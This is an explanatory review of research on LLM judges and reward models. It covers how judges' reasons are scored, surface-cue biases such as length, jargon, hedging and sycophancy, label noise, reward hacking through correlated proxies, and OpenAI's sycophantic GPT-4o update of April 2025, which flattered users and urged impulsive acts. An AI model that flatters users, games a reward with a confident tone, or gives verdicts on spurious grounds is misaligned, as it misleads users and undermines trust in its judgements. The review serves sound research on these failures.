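In the paper's main example, a user asks for adverts for something called Tips, on the theme of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". Response A has four slogans with hashtags. Response B has three labelled options with emojis, under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The human verdict was that B was better. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose B, but only o3 found most of the human reasons:

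| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit adverts | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

o3-mini praised B's emojis and clear labels. It also praised B for mentioning the character limit in its heading and criticised A for not mentioning it. Mentioning the limit is purely a surface cue, because o3-mini could have given the same reason even if every advert in B had been too long.

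The human list can also be disputed. Three of response A's four slogans have between 105 and 120 characters with their hashtags, but all four are under 100 without them. If the user meant 100 words, the whole of response A fits, and Wang and colleagues call the limit a word count at one point.

### Nineteen models

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models released in the year before their paper. Models that chose the raters' preferred response more often usually recovered more of the raters' reasons, but there were large exceptions. o3-mini matched the labels about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro were in the stronger group, though the best consistency scores were only about 0.4.

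The researchers call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually means that a model hides its real goals to pass training, and nothing here suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

Two checks tested the reliability of the scores. The first replaced the model that matches the reasons with a stronger one, and the judges' scores hardly changed (R² = 0.983). The second used a new creative-writing set with different raters, and the judges' ranking on it had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the HelpSteer3 items.

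These checks support the ranking more strongly than they support the individual matches. Random matching errors mostly cancel in an average over 1,000 pairs, as they did in the model rankings that Song and colleagues studied. The checks also would not reveal an error that both matching models tend to make. The researchers inspected 93 of the rewritten lists by hand, but neither reliability check compares the models' matches with a person's.

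### Rewarding reasons as well as labels

Wang and colleagues then used the human reasons to train judges, with this reward:

reward = label score × reason score

The label score is 1 if the judge chooses the raters' preferred response and 0 otherwise, so the judge gets no credit for good reasons when its verdict is wrong. The reason score is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose there are four human reasons, and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match. The share of the judge's reasons so far that have matched is 1 at the first match, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. Dividing the sum of these shares by the number of human reasons, four, gives a score of 0.60. If the judge had put the same three matches first, the score would be 0.75.

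A judge needs to be rewarded for its verdicts as well as its reasons. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts stopped following from them. The reason score also has a loophole. The list has no fixed length during training, so adding a reason at the end can raise the score if it matches one of the expert's and doesn't lower it otherwise. At test time, though, judges had to give a fixed number of reasons, such as five, so long lists can't explain the results.

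| | Before training | Trained on labels only | Trained on labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The last two rows are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the larger of the two models the researchers trained. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects subtle differences and is not swayed by style, and JudgeBench uses questions where one response is verifiably correct.

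Training on labels alone made the judge's reasons worse. Another model classified the reasons, and by its count the share that only praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. That share fell to almost zero when the reward included reasons. Both methods earned nearly identical label scores during training, so anyone watching only those scores would have missed the change.

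However, a judge that writes worse reasons hasn't necessarily checked less. If it is rewarded only for its labels, it has no incentive to write down what it found, so it could have compared the responses carefully and then written a careless list of reasons.

Part of the rise to 37% may come from the judge learning what these particular raters tend to mention, because it was trained on HelpSteer3 reasons and tested on more of them. On creative writing, where the reasons came from other people, the trained judge scored only 1.4 percentage points higher than the untrained one. The JudgeBench result is stronger evidence of better judging, because imitating raters' explanations wouldn't reveal which answer to a maths problem is correct.

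A separate group, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), has since used this reward as a baseline in *EnGRICH*. They report better results with a method that learns from human critiques what a good critique should cover, then applies this to pairs that have only labels. The comparison isn't quite even, because their method trained on 60,000 pairs, while the MetaJudge reward could use only the 12,000 that came with human critiques.

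Their measure also penalises a judge more for getting a point wrong than for missing it. A judge that covers three of four points correctly scores 0.86 if it leaves out the fourth and 0.75 if it misstates it. The measure still doesn't catch an invented flaw that isn't on the list.

### Checking only the decisive reason

A judge may only need to find what decided the choice, rather than every flaw that raters mentioned. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a checking model, which picks out the decisive factors in a reference explanation, looks for them in the judge's explanation and returns a yes or no. The paper calls a correct label that fails this check "spuriously correct". In its illustration, someone says that a presentation went terribly, and a judge prefers the kinder of two replies because it has bullet points.

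On HelpSteer3, the judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B chose the right response at similar rates, 74.7% and 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct labels were spurious, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Training Qwen3-14B on labels alone raised its spurious share from 40% to 47%, while a reward that required both the right label and the decisive reason lowered it to 29%. Both research groups found that training on labels alone can make a judge's reasons worse.

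The best judges score very differently under the two methods. GPT-5 in its thinking mode failed Lai and colleagues' check on only 12% of its correct HelpSteer3 labels, while no model that Wang and colleagues tested recovered much more than 40% of the raters' reasons. One explanation is that a judge can miss several secondary points and still pass a test of the decisive one. The reference explanations also differ, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for R-Align.

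For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged the comments of three raters. For the other two datasets, it had only the label and was told to explain why the labelled response was better. It had to look first for differences in accuracy or in following the request, and to cite style only if it found none. If the raters had chosen the longer response for its length, Gemini would probably have given a more substantive reason, such as accuracy, and a judge that correctly named length would fail the check.

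Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of spurious labels on all three datasets. It may be a very good judge, but it was also the checking model, and it compared its own explanations with references it had written. Human annotators repeated the check on 53 items, and Gemini's results matched theirs well (F1 = 0.90). This agreement supports the comparison of explanations, but it can't show that the reference explanations contain the raters' actual reasons.

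Lai and colleagues also used the judges as reward models and measured the performance of the resulting language models. On HelpSteer3, the share of verdicts with both the right label and the decisive reason correlated at 0.95 with this performance, compared with 0.37 for label accuracy alone. These figures appear to cover seven judges, including RRM-32B, which produced a language model whose performance collapsed. For the other six, the printed scores give correlations of 0.90 and 0.81, respectively. Checking reasons still predicts performance slightly better, but most of its advantage over label accuracy comes from one judge.

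### Reasons that fit a wrong verdict

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) show in *PRIMEAPE* why it isn't enough to check whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict, though this would be cheaper because it needs no expert reasons. They collected 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose between the responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice. Twelve automated judges did the same.

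The researchers read 390 of the judges' explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the request or the responses, and tried to work out which verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they identified that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from only 2%. When the verdict was right, they identified it from 85%. So the explanations fitted wrong verdicts about as well as right ones.

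The benchmark counts a judge's verdict as wrong when it differs from one annotator's label, but the annotator may sometimes be the one who erred. In one pair, the responses listed the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator preferred response A because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred B because A included benefits that most online software has, such as automatic updates. If that description of A is accurate, the judge had a good reason based on substance, while the annotator may have been responding to length.

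Comparing the judges' explanations with the annotator's own reasons did separate right verdicts from wrong ones. By an automatic measure, the explanations covered 36% to 39% of the human reasoning when the judge and annotator reached the same verdict, and 21% to 23% when they didn't. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since people who argue for opposite conclusions usually make different points. Mikhailov and colleagues also did not test the measure against people's judgements.

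### What the human list leaves out

Wang and colleagues treat the human reasons as the standard, and conclude from the judges' scores of about 0.4 that judges have a lot of room to improve. But they don't report how many of one rater's reasons another rater would find. Suppose a pair of responses has ten real flaws, and each expert names four at random. A second expert would then recover 40% of the first one's reasons on average, so a judge that scored 0.4 would be doing as well as a person.

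GPT-5 made the paper's lists by merging the comments of three raters, so the lists also don't give any one person's reasons. It kept only criticisms, which left out any strength that had decided a rater's choice. It dropped comments that conflicted with each other, although these could have shown where the raters' standards differed.

In one item, a user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One rater pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded this as extraneous when it made the list. When GPT-5 later judged the same pair, it gave the same sound reason and got no credit because the list no longer included it. Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning can be valid, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models mostly match their references. That argument is weaker if strong models tend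 to explain things the way Gemini does.

Raters may also come up with their reasons after choosing, as they did in the choice-blindness experiment. If a rater preferred a response for its length and then justified the choice by listing what the other one lacked, a judge that found the same gaps could get a perfect score without identifying what caused the choice.

For the creative-writing set, three annotators judged each of 350 pairs, and the researchers kept only the 207 on which all three agreed. (An appendix says that review and aggregation rules resolved the disagreements, which doesn't quite fit with removing those pairs.) This filter would work well if annotators judged substance and made independent mistakes. In the invented example from the start, three substance raters all agree on 37% of pairs, and their shared choice is right 93% of the time. Three polish-led raters all agree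 on 73% of pairs, but their shared choice is right only 57% of the time. Requiring agreement would keep about twice as many pairs from the worse panel while barely improving its labels.

Better lists would be expensive. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which rewards judges for critiques that resemble human ones, describes good human critiques as difficult and costly to collect. Its similarity measure was 85.7% accurate as a training signal, and the errors made training less stable.

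### Comparing two human raters

MetaJudge could also compare the reasons people give, which would show directly whether raters who agree have noticed the same things. Each rater would choose a response and list specific reasons, with the passage that supports each one, before seeing anyone else's. A model or a person would then match the reasons in the two lists one to one.

Researchers would have to calculate the score in both directions. If one rater lists four points and another lists only two of those, the second gave half of the first's reasons, while the first gave all of the second's. Researchers should also score pairs of raters who chose different responses, since their reasons may match almost as often as those of raters who chose the same one, as happened in LiveNLI.

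Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues report such a score, although both merged HelpSteer3 comments from three separate raters. PRIMEAPE can't provide one because only one person labelled each pair. Hong and colleagues made the closest human comparison described so far, but matching individual reasons would be more precise than using their broad categories.

Even with a perfect score, the reasons themselves would still need checking. Two people who both preferred response B because its heading gave a length of fewer than 100 characters would match perfectly, even if neither had counted them.

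## What reward models learn from labels that follow surface cues

A rater who picks a response for its headings distorts at most one label, but a reward model trained on many such labels can apply the same preference to every response it scores. The model might also follow the cue more strongly than the raters did. Researchers have tested this by comparing reward models' choices with people's on the same edited responses.

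### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They had GPT-4o add one feature to an answer it had written. In the paper's example for jargon, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

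Rewriting an answer can also change things it wasn't meant to, such as a clumsy phrase. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the edited answer again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites. For length, they asked for a longer answer with nothing else changed, so most of the extra text was probably padding.

Each feature had 100 pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these needed expert knowledge. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

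| Feature added | Reward models chose the edited answer | People chose the edited answer |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Sycophancy | Less often than people | About 50% |

People mostly disliked padding and needless jargon, but the reward models chose both far more often than people did. On jargon, the models also seemed poor at predicting which edited answers people would accept. They disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, when about 49% would be expected if their choices were unrelated to people's.

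The reward models didn't exaggerate every cue. They chose structured answers about as often as people did and flattering answers somewhat less often. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as automated judges, chose the flattering answer much more often, roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

The human verdicts on single pairs are unreliable. On the length pairs, an average of 71.9% of raters sided with the majority. Three people guessing between two answers would average 75%, though the option to call a tie lowers that figure. Any model's choices would often differ from these verdicts. The overall rates are more reliable because they average over many pairs. The majority preferred the longer answer in only about 30 of the 89 length pairs with a clear winner.

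### A weak pattern in the training data

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response in a pair was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The figure for jargon is barely above half, but far higher than the 20.9% for jargon that GPT-4o had added. One explanation is that jargon in ordinary responses often comes with expertise. Raters may choose such a response for its content, while the reward model learns to score jargon highly. It would then also give a higher score to an answer when someone adds jargon without improving the content. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

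On the edited pairs, people slightly disfavoured the features (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models favoured them (+0.36). The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but this leaves out the change of sign.

The comparison doesn't prove that the skewed labels caused the models' preferences, because all four models learned from the same collection. One source in that collection, OffsetBias, consists of data designed to reduce bias, so ordinary preference labels may be skewed differently.

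### Training on edited pairs

To correct the models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response and kept the original label. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature.

The average gap between how often the models and people chose the edited answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models chose vague answers 30 points less often and jargon 26 points less often, while their scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement with people on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. This disagreement rose by 4 or 5 points for structure and sycophancy, the two features the models hadn't exaggerated, although increases that small could be due to chance.

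A likely reason for the mixed results is that the feature appears only in the losing response of each new pair. The reward model can learn from these pairs that lists are bad, but it can't learn when a list would be useful. In effect, the new pairs add a surface cue that favours responses without lists.

### Reversing labels at random

In a separate part of the choice-blindness paper, Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu took about 160,000 training pairs from Anthropic's 2022 dataset and reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Wu then trained the small DeBERTa-v3-base and the much larger Gemma-2-2B on each version.

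Wu then measured two things on test pairs with their original labels. Accuracy is how often the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. The reward margin is how much higher that score is on average. According to a curve fitted to the results, the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy had barely moved by then:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Correlation between length and score |
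|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Wu presents the small fall in accuracy as a danger, because a developer who checks only accuracy wouldn't notice the bad labels. But the Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern even if the model learns perfectly from the labels it gets. If raters choose response A with probability p, and someone reverses a share s of the labels, A wins with probability:

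p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If raters choose the better response 70% of the time, reversing 20% of the labels lowers this to 62% and shrinks the score gap that fits the labels from 0.85 to 0.49. With enough data, the better response still scores higher until half the labels are reversed. In this ideal case, the score gap always halves before 25% of labels are reversed, so the result for DeBERTa is unsurprising. Gemma's higher figure must have another cause, perhaps in how it was trained.

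A smaller margin also does less harm than it may seem to. According to Lamparth and colleagues' 2026 work on reward biases, shrinking every score has the same effect as strengthening the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so a developer could compensate by weakening that penalty.

Randomly reversing enough labels does ruin a reward model's ranking of responses. Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels had been reversed, the picks were no better than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores for its picks still rose with more responses to choose from. This happens with any scores, since the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four, though Wu calls it an illusion of optimisation.

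In Wu's results, the Pearson correlation between length and reward also rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed, then fell to 0.15 with 50% reversed. Wu reports an increase from 0.16 to 0.39 at 50%, but the 0.39 is a rank correlation, which ignores how far apart the scores are.

The rise up to 30% suggests that the model relied more on length as the labels got noisier, perhaps because length is easier to learn than subtler signs of quality. At 50%, the labels contain no information about length or anything else, so they can't have taught the model to prefer longer responses. The remaining link probably comes from how the network processes long texts, and it affects only tiny differences between scores.

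### Why a shared cue is harder to detect

Collecting more labels helps against random errors but not against a shared cue, as with majority votes. The reward model learns to reward the cue, and more labels from the same raters reinforce this.

In the invented example, the polish-led raters choose the more polished response 90% of the time when polish is unrelated to quality. A reward model that scored only polish would match 90% of their labels on new pairs, but it would score the better response higher only half the time. A model that always scored the better response higher would match 54% of the labels. A developer who chose between the two models by their accuracy on held-out labels would pick the one that scored only polish.

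Wu's random reversals would have lowered agreement between raters, which gives a project some warning, but a shared cue leaves the labels consistent and easy to predict. The effect of Wu's reversals also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels on the closest pairs nearly eliminated the margin, while reversing the 30% on the clearest pairs left it largely intact.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a systematic preference passes from raters to a language model. If raters tend to prefer responses that agree with a user's false belief over responses that correct it, the reward model will usually give agreement a higher average score. Light training then makes agreement more common. With heavier training, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can have the same effect, even if agreement scores lower on average.

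To see how common such gaps are, they had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set made agreement with the mistake more likely on these prompts and less likely on the others.

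Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the lean towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the response, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but many chatbots collect this kind of feedback from their users.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model many people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

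OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. In a shorter post days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

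In testing, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company went with the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

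The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users reward flattery in the moment, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and do well in the test as a result. The expert testers instead judged whether the model followed OpenAI's published guidelines, so their doubts were more independent evidence than approval from another set of users would have been.

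OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B results are good.

### How a cue stops tracking quality

Training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness, even if the cue that raters followed was a good guide to correctness when they gave their labels. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true goal on the original model's outputs. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a model that does worse on the true goal than the original model did.

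The correlation can disappear, as an invented example shows. Suppose a language model answers half of a set of questions correctly. It sounds confident on 80% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. A confident answer is then right 80% of the time, so raters who follow tone do fairly well. Suppose the reward model learns from their labels to give 2.3 points for a confident tone and 0.5 for a correct answer, the same weights as for polish and substance in the earlier example.

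If training works perfectly, the result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / penalty strength)

The language model can't give answers it hasn't learned, so training can change only the tone of each answer. At a penalty strength of 1, the odds of a confident tone rise about tenfold on every question, including those the model gets wrong. At a strength of 0.5, they rise about a hundredfold.

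| | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Confident answers that are right | All answers that are right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 1.4 |
| After training | 98% | 71% | 58% | 50% | 2.2 |
| After training with half the penalty | Nearly 100% | 96% | 51% | 50% | 2.5 |

Before training, the model uses a confident tone mainly when its answer is right, so labels that favour the tone are good evidence of which responses are correct. Training rewards the tone whether or not the answer is right, so the model starts using it for wrong answers too. The reward then keeps rising while the model gets no more answers right, because the labels are a poor guide to the new responses.

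Real models also answer some questions correctly only some of the time, and the reward for correctness would improve accuracy a little on those. A cue can also do harm while it is still useful. In the simulated environments of *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the correlation between the proxy and the true goal was lower after training but mostly still high, and reward hacking still occurred.

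Removing one cue can push a model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long responses. The responses got shorter but sounded more confident, and the model got fewer trivia questions right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The researchers conclude that the pressure to score well moved from length to confidence. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, since hedges and reasoning take up words and a model that has to be brief may drop them first.

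They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far. To find out, developers have to look at what a language model writes after training with the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind. The same limit applies to the edited training pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the corrected reward models only on fixed responses.

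### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models still have several of these biases, though not always in the same direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older DeBERTa model and four recent ones, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. All five are publicly available and fairly small, so the results may not hold for the reward models that large companies use internally.

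To test the effect of length, the researchers lengthened correct answers to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the result. The older model favoured the long versions. Several recent models were instead more likely to choose a short wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

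Hedging lowered scores in every reward model tested. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong answers by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for sounding sure even when it is likely to be wrong.

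The test for sycophancy used only questions that the reward model could otherwise answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. The best recent model did so 24% of the time, but another, from the Allen Institute for AI, did so 58% of the time.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length and hedging without retraining the models, and with little effect on overall accuracy. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that separated, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it before the model calculated its score. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because making the models agree less with users who were wrong also made them agree less with users who were right.
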